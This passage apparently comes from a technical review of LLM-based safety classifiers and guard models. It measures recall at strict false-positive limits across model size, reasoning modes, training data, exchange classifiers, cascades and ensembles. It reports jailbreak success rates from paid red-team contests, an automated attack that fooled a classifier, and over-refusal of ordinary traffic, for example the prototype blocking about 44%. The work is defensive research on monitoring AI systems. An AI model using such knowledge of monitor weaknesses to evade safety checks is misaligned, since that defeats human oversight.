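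Recall at strict limits improved less clearly in *Reasoning's Razor*, a study from Apple that mainly concerns reasoning but also tested five general-purpose models without it. The researchers asked each model whether a prompt or response was safe and used the probability of the word "Unsafe" as the score. These are the averages over nine safety datasets:

| Model | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 5% | Recall at 15% |
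|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 0.801 | 21.7% | 41.8% | 60.2% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.882 | 31.8% | 57.4% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.876 | 33.5% | 58.0% | 75.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.885 | 32.6% | 62.3% | 77.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 0.879 | 36.1% | 62.5% | 78.1% |

Increasing the Llama model's size from 1 to 8 billion parameters improved the results in every column. It cut the ranking error from 0.199 to 0.118, or by about 16% per doubling, within the range Wu and Wei found for probes. Among the Qwen models, using more than four times as many parameters raised recall at the strictest limit by less than three percentage points and barely changed AUROC.

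The Qwen average is flat because a large drop on one dataset cancelled most of the gains on the others. From 7 to 32 billion parameters, AUROC rose on eight of the nine datasets, for example from 0.928 to 0.956 on OpenAI's moderation data, but fell from 0.740 to 0.634 on the responses in WildGuardTest. The two ROC curves for that dataset cross, with the larger model catching slightly more unsafe responses at a 1% false positive rate (18.2% against 16.7%) but fewer at 15% (39.0% against 44.4%). The instructions did not define "unsafe", so neither model had the labellers' standard to work from, and the larger one may have applied a different standard.

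On BeaverTails, a higher AUROC did not bring higher recall under a strict limit on false positives. AUROC rose from 0.875 to 0.899 between the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models, but recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 36.6% to 29.0%.

### When a larger model does worse

Some of these reversals are probably noise. When Wu and Wei fitted their formula to two neighbouring sizes of Qwen2.5, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, where a negative value means the larger model did worse. With three neighbouring sizes, α was always positive but still ranged from 0.10 to 0.28. The estimate became stable only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. The Qwen models in *Reasoning's Razor* differ in size by a factor of less than five, so their flat average is weak evidence that increasing size has stopped helping.

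Larger models also improve unevenly on other detection tasks. *Reasoning's Razor* also tested hallucination detection, which means spotting answers that a source document doesn't support. Average recall at 1% false positives was 3% for the smaller Llama model and 29% for the larger. It was 46.1% for Qwen at both 7 and 14 billion parameters, then 51% at 32 billion. Among models that check whether an answer matches a reference solution, false positives went up and down as size increased from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Checking answers is different from judging harm, but this result is a reason not to assume that the next size up will raise fewer false alarms.

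A small model can also look worse than it is because its default threshold is poorly suited to the data. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model classified only 44.7% of prompts correctly at the default threshold of 0.5, but its AUROC on the same prompts was 0.913. It ranked the prompts well, so a different threshold would have removed many of its errors without any increase in model size.

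### Small models with training against large models without it

Model size matters most when the model gets no help with the task. In *Scaling behavior of large language models in emotional safety classification*, Pinzuti, Tüscher and Ferreira Castro (2025) had Llama models sort short texts about mental health into safe, borderline and unsafe. Random guessing would be about 33% accurate.

| Llama model | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with three examples per class |
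|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| 3 billion | 50.9% | 78.0% |
| 8 billion | 48.7% | 80.6% |
| 70 billion | 66.1% | 87.4% |

Without examples, only the largest of the four models did noticeably better than the others. With nine examples in its instructions, the smallest model did much better than the largest did without any. When all four had examples, the largest still did best, so size helped even with examples.

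Accuracy doesn't show which of the two errors improved, and the scores by type of harm illustrate why this matters. When given examples, the model with 1 billion parameters recognised 100% of texts about suicide and self-harm, but 0% of texts about violence and 0% of those about drugs. A model that answers "suicide" to almost everything would produce the same pattern, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the model can tell one kind of text from another.

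After fine-tuning, however, the same small model recognised 81% of the texts about suicide, 99% of those about violence and 78% of those about drugs. It averaged 86%, slightly above the 84% of the largest model with examples, but missed about four times as many suicide texts (19% against 4.5%). DistilBERT, an older and much smaller language model fine-tuned on the same kind of data, came close to the small Llama model in all three categories. GPT-3.5 wrote the test texts, and Pinzuti and colleagues warn that its style may have revealed the labels. If so, the task was easier than real moderation, and the results probably understate the advantage of size.

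*Reasoning's Razor* also reports that a smaller fine-tuned model outperformed a larger one without fine-tuning, at a strict false positive limit of 1%. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters caught 31.8% of harmful items before safety training and 40.0% after it. The Qwen model with 32 billion parameters caught 36.1% without safety training.

Anthropic's classifiers improved on both errors while the base model got smaller. Sharma and colleagues built their first prototype from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A later version, built from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, stopped more of the recorded attacks with a false positive rate of about 1.74%. But the researchers had also expanded the list of harmless topics, changed the training data and reset the thresholds. The comparison also favors the new version because attackers had not yet had a chance to target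 it. In a separate automated test, a fine-tuned Haiku classifier stopped more jailbreaks and caused fewer extra refusals than Sonnet prompted to do the same job.

### Where the returns flatten

With training and data held constant, a larger base model usually improves the whole trade-off between the two error rates. The best-controlled experiments, by Sharma and colleagues and by Wu and Wei, show this. The exceptions come mostly from comparisons of untrained models over a narrow range of sizes.

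Further gains soon require much larger models. On Wu and Wei's jailbreak task, going from 1 to 8 billion parameters lowers the ranking error by 0.060, and going from 8 to 64 billion lowers it by another 0.039. For general-purpose models without safety training, most of the visible improvement at a 1% false positive rate came below about 8 billion parameters. None of these comparisons covers a false positive limit stricter than 0.1%, and Anthropic's later system flagged only 0.05% of live queries, so the benefit of larger models at the rates large services need remains largely unmeasured.

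The gain from one step up in model size is also small enough to be mistaken for a change of threshold. Under the bell-curve assumption, each doubling of a Qwen2.5 model's size adds about 0.13 to d′ on true and false statements and 0.18 on general harm. With gains this small, a developer who moves up one size and keeps the default threshold will probably not see both error rates fall.

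## Reasoning before the verdict

A developer can also make a classifier more capable by letting it write out its reasoning before it decides. Many models can work with or without this step, so a researcher can measure its effect without changing the model's size or weights. *Reasoning's Razor* finds that reasoning usually makes verdicts a little more accurate at the default threshold but lowers recall under a strict limit on false positives.

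### Reading a score from a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a tester has to turn these probabilities into a score for harm. In *Reasoning's Razor*, the researchers gave each model the item and the start of an answer, cut off just before the word "Safe" or "Unsafe". They then read the probabilities of those two words:

s = P(Unsafe) ÷ (P(Safe) + P(Unsafe))

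With reasoning on, the model first writes its reasoning r, and the researchers append the same unfinished answer. The score is then P(Unsafe | x, r), the probability of "Unsafe" given the item x and that reasoning. The score might have been different if the model had reasoned differently.

These probabilities hold much more information than the verdict alone. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares how well each detects wrong answers to maths problems. For Google's Gemma 3, the yes-or-no verdict had an AUROC of 0.703, while the probability of "yes" had an AUROC of 0.848. A bare verdict has only one useful operating point, so its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity.

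A tester can also ask the model to state its confidence, which works even when a company hides the token probabilities. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) point out in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* that this number needs to be converted into a harm score. If a model answers "safe" with 95% confidence, the item's harm score is 0.05, not 0.95.

### One model with reasoning on and off

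The Apple researchers tested the five general-purpose Llama and Qwen2.5 models from the previous section and three reasoning models: QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. They prompted the general-purpose models to write an explanation before giving a verdict, and they stopped the reasoning models from reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning section. They also fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 127,600 safety examples with written reasoning from the training data of GuardReasoner, a guard model that reasons before it answers. For hallucination detection, they added Lynx, a pair of fine-tuned Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters.

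Nine datasets covered the safety of prompts and responses, and six covered hallucinations. For each model, the researchers measured accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 and then tightened the threshold to find recall at fixed false positive rates. These are the averages for safety:

| Model | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy without | Recall at 1% false positives with reasoning | Recall at 1% without |
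|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 80.6% | 76.9% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama 1B | 65.8% | 54.5% | 3.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 8B | 77.7% | 80.0% | 29.5% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.9% | 78.6% | 21.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 81.9% | 79.4% | 30.4% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 81.8% | 80.5% | 24.1% | 36.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 80.6% | 80.4% | 8.1% | 31.7% |
| K2-Think | 82.4% | 81.7% | 16.1% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 80.2% | 81.9% | 22.3% | 39.9% |

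Reasoning lowered recall at the 1% limit for all nine models. It raised accuracy for seven, but by less than three percentage points for five of those.

Reasoning gave the fine-tuned Llama model one of the largest gains in accuracy but made it worse at ranking items, with AUROC falling from 0.884 to 0.855. Recall also fell, from 62.6% to 46.0% at a false positive rate of 5% and from 19.8% to 3.7% at a rate of 0.1%. On OpenAI's moderation data, reasoning raised accuracy from 66.6% to 81.4% but lowered AUROC from 0.950 to 0.921. The model separated harmful from harmless items better without reasoning on this data, but its accuracy was lower because the default threshold suited its scores badly, as it did for the smallest Llama model on ToxicChat.

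In hallucination detection, by contrast, reasoning often improved the overall ranking. With reasoning, QwQ-32B's AUROC rose from 0.889 to 0.921, and its recall at a 15% false positive rate rose from 77.4% to 84.8%. But its recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 51.8% to 39.2%, so the ROC curves with and without reasoning cross. Average recall at 1% was lower with reasoning for all ten models tested on this task, though only by about one point for K2-Think.

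### How confident mistakes use up the allowance

When the fine-tuned model reasoned before giving its verdict, most of its safety scores were below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without reasoning, its scores were more moderate, often between 0.3 and 0.7, and its wrong verdicts were also less confident.

Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order of the items, so pushing every score towards 0 or 1 does not lower recall if it preserves their order. Recall falls when safe items score near 1 alongside the harmful ones. A strict threshold then has to separate items within this group, where an item's rank is only weakly related to whether it is harmful.

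At its default threshold, the fine-tuned model flagged an average of 76.9% of harmful items and 15.3% of safe ones. With 1,000 items of each kind, that is 769 correct flags and 153 false ones. A 1% limit on the false positive rate allows only 10 false flags. If the model's scores ranked the flagged items randomly, a threshold that kept 10 of the 153 false flags would keep the same fraction of the correct ones, about 50, for a recall of 5%. The measured recall was 13.8%, which is better than random but still means losing most of the correct flags.

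To see where the confidence comes from, the researchers stopped the reasoning after each token and recorded the score. In one example from ToxicChat, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially gave a safe prompt a 9% probability of being unsafe, which rose to 99% by the end of its reasoning. At a threshold of 0.95, the model would have allowed the prompt at the start but flagged it at the end.

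The average probability of "unsafe" across all false positives also climbed steadily during the reasoning. This average is weaker evidence than it looks, because it includes only items that the model wrongly flagged after reasoning, so every item had to finish above 0.5. The selection leaves out safe items whose scores fell, but it doesn't explain why the scores finished so close to 1.

At the default threshold, the same Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe items without reasoning. Reasoning cleared 705 of these false alarms but caused 63 new ones, leaving 453. Yet the model's overall accuracy on safety dropped from 80.0% to 77.7%, so it must have missed more harmful items than before. Recall at the 1% limit was also slightly lower with reasoning.

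### Where reasoning helped at a strict limit

On CovidQA, a hallucination dataset with questions about COVID-19, reasoning raised QwQ-32B's recall at 1% false positives from 26.6% to 70.6%. With reasoning, the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of faithful answers at its default threshold, so tightening the limit to 1% removed few correct flags. K2-Think and the DeepSeek model improved by similar amounts on this dataset. But recall for the 8-billion-parameter Lynx fell from 68.8% to 57.4%, even though it wrongly flagged only 4.2% of faithful answers by default. A low default false positive rate evidently helps, but it doesn't guarantee that reasoning will improve recall.

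The researchers also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On ToxicChat, this raised recall at the 1% limit from 21.5% to 40.1% for QwQ-32B with reasoning, and from 35.9% to 55.0% for K2-Think. The instruction must have changed how the models ranked the highest-scoring items, because the tester resets the threshold to give the same false positive rate, so more caution about flagging could not by itself have raised recall. Across the datasets, the models still did better at the 1% limit without reasoning.

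A more reliable fix was to run the model with and without reasoning and average the two scores. If the reasoning score is always close to 0 or 1, items that the model flags after reasoning get an average between 0.5 and 1, and the rest get an average below 0.5. The average therefore keeps the reasoned verdict at the default threshold of 0.5 and uses the finer score from the run without reasoning to rank items within each group.

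On CovidQA, the average gave QwQ-32B a recall of 79.2%, better than either mode alone. It helped less on safety, where recall at the 1% limit for the five general-purpose models ranged from 3.1 points below to 1.3 points above the result without reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B reached its best accuracy, 82.2%, with the average, but its recall was 33.0%, compared with 36.1% without reasoning. Averaging also requires generating the full reasoning for every item, plus a second run.

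### Asking the model how sure it is

Stated confidence did much worse than token probabilities at a strict limit. The researchers asked QwQ-32B for a verdict and a confidence from 0 to 100, then scored the same nine safety datasets with stated confidence and with token probabilities.

| Score | Average recall at 1%, without reasoning | Average recall at 1%, with reasoning | Datasets with zero recall, without / with reasoning |
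|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% | 0 / 0 |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% | 5 / 4 |

The two scores ranked items similarly by how suspicious they were. Their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, averaged 0.86 without reasoning and 0.81 with it. The likely problem is that models output only a few different numbers. If 2% of safe items receive "unsafe, 95" and no item receives a higher score, a threshold at 95 exceeds a 1% limit on false positives, and a threshold above 95 flags nothing.

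Sun and colleagues counted the distinct levels of stated confidence that nine models used on three question-answering and language-inference benchmarks. The count ranged from 1 to 13 across 25 combinations of model and benchmark. GPT-4o-mini ranked items well on one benchmark but used just two levels. Recalibrating such scores doesn't help, because it changes the values without splitting any ties. Where token probabilities were available, they gave finer scores without extra model calls.

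Reasoning improved stated confidence on average, and on three of the nine safety datasets it made stated confidence better than the token score. Prompting QwQ-32B for a confidence as well as a verdict about doubled the recall of its token score with reasoning, from 8.1% under the ordinary prompt to 16.8%. Without reasoning, the change of prompt made almost no difference. The loss from reasoning therefore depends partly on the prompt, and a single figure for it would be misleading.

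### Reasoning guards in 2026

The models in *Reasoning's Razor* date from 2024 and 2025. Later tests of guard models are broadly consistent with its findings, but they add less independent evidence than one might expect from their number.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained two versions of one small Llama model on GuardReasoner's data, one to write its reasoning before the verdict and the other to write only the verdict. Over three training runs each, average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without, so reasoning showed no benefit. This is the cleanest test of whether training a guard to reason is worthwhile, but it reports F1 and not recall at a strict limit.

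At the 1% limit, Na found that a reasoning guard caught 10.1% of harmful items, while a 395-million-parameter classifier that reads the text once and outputs a label caught 44.8%. The two models also differ in architecture and original training, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

A companion study, Na's *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), examined a version of GuardReasoner that also reads images. Its scores were at 0 or 1 for 99.8% of items, and at a 1% false positive rate it kept only about a tenth of its recall. It took about 10 seconds per verdict, compared with 68 milliseconds for a smaller model without reasoning. GuardReasoner was better overall than the smaller model at judging prompts (an F1 of 78.7 against 75.9), mostly because of two image datasets. The smaller model was slightly better at judging responses.

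Na suspects that these guards settle on a verdict before they start to reason. When the text guard reasoned from scratch several times, the majority verdict differed from the original on about 5% of items. For the image-reading guard, two separate attempts disagreed on 2.5% of texts and 7.8% of images. This agreement shows that the verdict depends little on which reasoning the guard writes, but the guard might still reach a different verdict with no reasoning at all, since the reasoning in every attempt could push the verdict in the same direction.

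All these guards, like Apple's fine-tuned Llama model, learned from GuardReasoner's data or its successor. A different way of training a guard to reason might produce fewer confident mistakes. Some newer guards replace the written reasoning with a few internal steps that nobody can read directly. *RealGuard* (2026) cuts the number of reasoning tokens by a factor of 82 to 167 this way. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports that another such model, LR-Guard, flagged 4.0% of safe prompts and missed 4.5% of unsafe ones on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with alarming words. Both error rates are low, but they were measured at one operating point, so they don't show whether the model would still make these mistakes at a stricter threshold.

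### Averaging several attempts at reasoning

A single piece of reasoning may make a model look more certain than it is. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had GPT-4o and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters rate the quality of chatbot answers on a scale. Without reasoning, each model spread its probability over several ratings. With reasoning, the spread was smaller in every reported comparison. When GPT-4o scored one answer at a time, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 to 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues attribute the narrower spread to the model committing to one line of reasoning.

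An operator could try to recover the lost uncertainty by having the model reason K times and averaging the scores:

average score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) ÷ K

If each score is almost exactly 0 or 1, averaging ten attempts gives at most about eleven levels. Averaging also helps only if the attempts disagree. In Na's image-reading guard, two attempts disagreed on 2.5% of texts. A guard that is evenly split on a text gives different verdicts on two attempts half the time, so even if all the disagreement came from such texts, they would make up only 5% of the total. Most other texts would keep an average near 0 or 1, and confident mistakes would stay at the top of the ranking.

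Evidence from other tasks also suggests that a model that reasons through the same question several times can repeat the same mistake. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, eight times per question, on maths and multiple-choice benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on a set of four-option science questions, the probability of a match rose from 65% to 77%. This measure doesn't carry over directly to a safe-or-unsafe verdict, because any two wrong answers match when there are only two options. The models were also wrong less often with reasoning on, and Althoubi found that the two effects roughly cancelled out in majority-vote accuracy.

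The same experiments give another reason to check a score before setting a threshold on it. When the smaller Qwen3 model assigned a higher probability to its written answer, that answer was more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on.

Averaging can produce a finer score when the attempts differ enough, for example when the tester rewords the question. Sun and colleagues asked ten versions of each question and trained a simple formula to combine the answers. On a language-inference benchmark, the area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.80 to 0.95 for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. For GPT-4o-mini, it fell from 0.96 to 0.91, which means the combined score ranked the items less accurately and would not help an operator, even if it had more levels.

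### Unfamiliar policies

Reasoning can help more when the classifier must apply rules it did not learn in training. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (2026) tested a model on a company policy that drew boundaries the model had not seen before. The model made the right decision 88.0% of the time with reasoning and 70.7% without it. In another part of the study, the researchers detected no effect from reasoning.

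NVIDIA's *Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B*, the documentation for a guard model that can run with or without reasoning, similarly recommends turning reasoning off for standard harm categories and on for complex or novel policies. NVIDIA trained the model on one-sentence explanations to keep the reasoning fast.

IBM also offers its Granite Guardian model with and without reasoning. Artificial Analysis ran both models in both modes on the same 7,232 prompts, using identical criteria for the two Granite modes. This is a fair way to compare the modes as shipped. But Artificial Analysis converted every answer to "safe" or "unsafe", which gives each mode a single operating point per dataset, so the comparison can't test the loss of recall at a 1% limit. The prompts also cover ordinary harm categories, where NVIDIA expects the faster mode to do well.

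To save money, an operator can have the model reason only about items on which it is unsure. In the company-policy test, this approach used reasoning on half the items and made the right decision 85.7% of the time. It was less accurate than reasoning about every item because the model without reasoning was often confident and wrong about unfamiliar boundaries, and those errors didn't trigger reasoning.

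## Training data, context and combined classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are trained on example prompts and responses that a language model writes for each rule in a constitution, a list of plain-language rules about forbidden and permitted content. Anthropic replaced the prototype with a successor that enforced the same weapons rules but used a smaller base model. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic fell from about 44% to 1.74%, and the successor stopped at least as many attacks. The gain must have come from the training data, the thresholds or other details of the training.

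### How much better the successor was

Sharma and colleagues compared the two versions on a sample of prompts sent to the prototype during a paid contest to break it. Without classifiers, about 14% of these attacks got past the Claude model's own safety training. The prototype's prompt classifier reduced that to 2%, and adding its response classifier reduced it to 0.5%, so together they stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The successor let fewer attacks through than the prototype did.

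Resetting the thresholds can't have lowered both errors, and the formula for d′ gives a rough idea of the gain in separation. A sensitivity of 96% with a false positive rate of 44% corresponds to a d′ of about 2, and the same sensitivity with a rate of 1.74% corresponds to 3.9. If Anthropic had simply raised the prototype's threshold until it refused 1.74% of traffic, the prototype would have stopped fewer than half of these attacks. (The calculation assumes bell-shaped scores and treats all refused traffic as harmless.)

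The evidence on attacks is weaker than the evidence on refusals because the contestants had adapted only to the prototype. Their successful attacks exploited its particular weak points, so a different classifier of equal quality would have stopped some of them. The paper's main text reports a lower attack success rate for the successor, but an appendix reports the same level of robustness for both. Even if robustness did not improve, refusals fell by a factor of 25 with no measured loss of sensitivity.

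### Why harmless examples raise sensitivity

Sharma and colleagues attribute much of the drop in refusals to a longer list of permitted content. They tested the value of such a list on a later classifier for chemical weapons. Its permitted topics include school chemistry, the chemistry of cooking and laboratory safety. The list also covers ordinary tasks, such as gardening advice, and crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, which this classifier is not supposed to flag.

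When the researchers added training examples from this list to a general pool of harmless text, robustness to jailbreaks improved by over 40%. Harmless examples can help a classifier catch attacks because the tester has to limit false positives. Suppose harmful prompts score 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and chemistry homework also scores close to 3. The tester has to set the threshold at 3 to avoid flagging the homework, and so catches only half of the harmful prompts. If training on harmless chemistry lowers the homework scores, the tester can lower the threshold to 2.33 and catch 75%.

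Leaving any of the three kinds of permitted content (harmless chemistry, harmless text on other subjects, and harmful text on other subjects) out of the training data reduced performance, especially for the classifier that reads responses. In preliminary experiments, the researchers also reduced false positives by finding topics that a classifier refused too often, adding them to the permitted list and retraining.

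Examples close to the boundary help only if their labels are correct. For the chemical-weapons classifier, Sharma and colleagues left out data from automated attacks because its supposedly harmless examples were too similar to the forbidden categories, although similar data had improved the earlier weapons classifiers. They also recommend removing refusals and off-topic answers from the synthetic data, and warn that poor-quality attack examples can make a classifier worse. Not all of this advice comes from controlled experiments.

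The remaining false positives were concentrated in difficult chemistry. The chemical-weapons classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They blocked 3.4% of real chatbot conversations about chemistry, in addition to the 3.6% that the Claude model refused by itself. Larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of the exam questions at equal robustness, so at least some of these errors came from limited knowledge of chemistry.

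### More data and more varied data

Sharma and colleagues isolated the effect of the amount of data by training several classifiers from the same Haiku model on different fractions of the training set. Classifiers trained on more data caught a substantially larger share of jailbreaks at a fixed limit on false positives. In another experiment, which used only a quarter of the training data, they varied the number of transformations, such as translation and paraphrasing, used to rewrite the training examples. Using more transformations generally also increased the share of jailbreaks caught at a fixed limit.

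More data eventually stops helping a simple classifier. Cunningham and colleagues trained their linear probe on about a quarter of their available data because adding more did not improve it. This fits Wu and Wei's formula, in which each model's error approaches a minimum that more labels cannot reduce.

The range of training data can matter more than the amount. Kramár and colleagues tested probes on requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them embedded in prompts of up to a million tokens. One probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, was trained only on short prompts and missed 88% of these requests in long prompts. The same kind of probe trained on long prompts as well cost 22 times as much to train, but it missed only 1.3%, and its false positive rate on long harmless prompts rose only from zero to 1.2%.

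Earlier training on a different definition of harm can make a model a worse classifier. Sharma and colleagues built classifiers from three versions of Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same data and settings, and the version without assistant training made the best one. They suggest that a model trained to treat all talk of explosives as harmful has trouble learning a rule that covers only chemical weapons. Wu and Wei found that assistant training slightly improved their probes, but those probes were built to tell true statements from false ones, a task where a model's earlier training on harm matters much less.

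### Reading a response together with its prompt

Some responses can't be judged without the prompt. "Yes, that amount is enough" is harmless if the question was about flour and alarming if it was about poison. Showing the classifier the prompt can therefore reduce both false positives and false negatives without changing the model.

Cunningham and colleagues compared two systems. The older design used one classifier for prompts and a smaller one for responses. The newer design used a single exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. The researchers set both systems' thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They paid people to attack the systems and counted high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Attackers found 13 in 695,000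 attempts against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Refusals on live traffic also fell, from 0.073% to 0.038%.

The researchers used their standard prompt classifier as the exchange classifier without any special training, so new training data can't explain the difference. But a larger model now checked the responses, which increased computation by 50%, so some of the gain may come from the model's size. The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although the researchers doubt that this affected the comparison much.

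A longer input also gives a classifier more opportunities for error. Kramár and colleagues compared several ways to turn a score for every token into one score for the whole prompt. These are results on very long prompts, with thresholds set on short ones:

| How the probe combines token scores | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
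| Sum of the highest token scores | 0% | 82.1% |

Averaging over hundreds of thousands of tokens drowns out a short harmful passage. Taking the highest scores preserves it, but also picks up the few innocent tokens that happen to score high, and a longer prompt contains more of those. The short window avoids most of both problems. (The probes also differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate this one choice.)

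A classifier that scores a response as the model writes it has to judge incomplete text, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training so that tokens with high harm scores count most and tokens that look harmless count very little. They also averaged the scores over 16 neighbouring tokens so that a single spike would not trigger a flag. Each change let fewer attacks through at the same refusal rate, and using both worked best.

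Flagging a harmful response too late is another kind of miss. Sharma and colleagues cut off responses at the point where their classifier flagged them and checked what the user would already have seen. Of 10,000 attacks, 117 had produced harmful content by then. A test that scores only complete responses would count all 117 as caught.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious items to a stronger one. If only items that both classifiers flag get blocked, then

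sensitivity = s₁ × s₂

false positive rate = f₁ × f₂

Here s₁ and f₁ are the shares of harmful and safe items that the first classifier passes on, and s₂ and f₂ are the corresponding shares of those items that the second classifier flags. If the first classifier passes on 98% of harmful items, the second never receives the other 2%. If the second then flags 95% of the harmful items it receives, the cascade's sensitivity is 93.1%.

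Cascades for other detection tasks have long worked the same way. *Multi-Stage Classifier Design* (2012) describes a standard set-up, dating from 2001, in which every stage has a very high detection rate and a mediocre false alarm rate. Three stages that each keep 99% of the targets they receive and 30% of everything else would together keep 97% of targets and 2.7% of the rest.

Anthropic's first stage sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. If the second stage flags 1% of the safe items it receives, the cascade's false positive rate is 0.055%; if it flags 5%, the rate is 0.275%. The developer can't estimate the share it will flag from a test on ordinary traffic, because the first stage forwards the safe items that look most harmful. Suppose the second stage flags 1% of all safe items when it works alone. If the first stage forwards every one of those items, the second stage flags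 about 18% of the safe items it receives. The cascade's false positive rate is then still 1%, so the first stage saves computing time but prevents no false alarms.

For the system that Cunningham and colleagues ran on live traffic, f₂ was apparently low. About 5.5% of traffic reached the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic. Some of those flags may have been correct, so f₂ was at most about 0.9% (0.05/5.5).

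Overlap has the opposite effect on sensitivity. A cascade misses every attack that either stage misses, so it misses no more than its weaker stage if both miss the same attacks, and more if they miss different ones. Adding a first stage therefore can't make the cascade more sensitive than the second stage alone if the thresholds stay the same. But a first stage can free up money for a stronger second stage, or allow a lower threshold there because it removes some false alarms first.

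When Cunningham and colleagues replaced their exchange classifier with a cascade, the main gain was a reduction in compute. The cascade's first stage was about a third of the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. The cascade had about the same rate of high-risk vulnerabilities as the exchange classifier and about the same refusal rate (0.036% against 0.038%), but used less than a fifth of the compute. Much of the saving came from a newer base model and more efficient software, since the updated second stage used a third of the exchange classifier's compute even when run alone.

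Kramár and colleagues used a cascade in which a probe allowed prompts that scored below a lower threshold, flagged those that scored above an upper one, and sent the rest to a prompted Gemini model to decide. The best version used Gemini for under 10% of prompts and had a lower error than either the probe or Gemini alone, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The error measure also weights a false positive on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so an operator with other priorities might choose differently.

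In this cascade, using Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage gave lower error at every cost than using Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is more expensive and the stronger general model. On their own, Pro flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions and missed 16.0% of short attack prompts, while Flash flagged 14.1% and missed 8.6%. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.5 for Pro and 2.4 for Flash, so the two models discriminated about equally well on these prompts, but Pro had a higher threshold for flagging.

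### Flagging when any classifier flags

Instead of requiring agreement, an operator can block an item if any of several classifiers flags it. This rule raises sensitivity, but it also adds up false alarms. For k classifiers with false positive rates f₁ to f_k whose false alarms are independent of one another,

combined false positive rate = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_k)

If the false alarms are not independent, the combined rate lies somewhere between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates. Here are the possible results for two classifiers that each have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%, assuming that their errors are independent:

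| Rule | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 90% | 5% |
| Flag if either flags | 99% | 9.75% |
| Flag if both flag | 81% | 0.25% |

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026), an automated attack altered 100 harmful prompts to fool one small classifier, which then scored 49 of them as safe. Leong compared its scores with those of three classifiers that the attack had not targeted. A prompt was flagged if the scores differed by more than they did on 95% of clean prompts. Comparison with the best single classifier caught 46 of the 49 prompts (93.9%). Comparison with the best pair caught 48 (98.0%), and adding the third classifier caught no more.

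Leong kept the same thresholds when adding classifiers, so the combined false alarm rate could rise. Each classifier has a false alarm rate of about 5% by design. Two together could have a rate anywhere from 5% to 10%, and it would be 9.75% if their false alarms are independent. The single best classifier might also have caught two more prompts if its threshold had allowed a 9.75% false alarm rate, so Leong treats the 98.0% as an upper bound. To keep the total at 5%, each of the two classifiers would need a rate of about 2.5%, and nobody has measured the pair at that setting. The gain is also only two prompts, and Leong chose the best pair after seeing the results.

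Combining verdicts from a single model can also increase both recall and false positives. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard model that gives separate verdicts on whether a prompt is safe, what kind of harm it involves and whether it is a jailbreak. Flagging a prompt on any of the three produced the highest recall on two sets of adversarial prompts. On OpenAI's moderation data, however, the additional verdicts caused more false positives on borderline prompts and lowered the score by 6.1 points. The developers dropped the jailbreak verdict from their default rule because the safety verdict already caught most jailbreaks.

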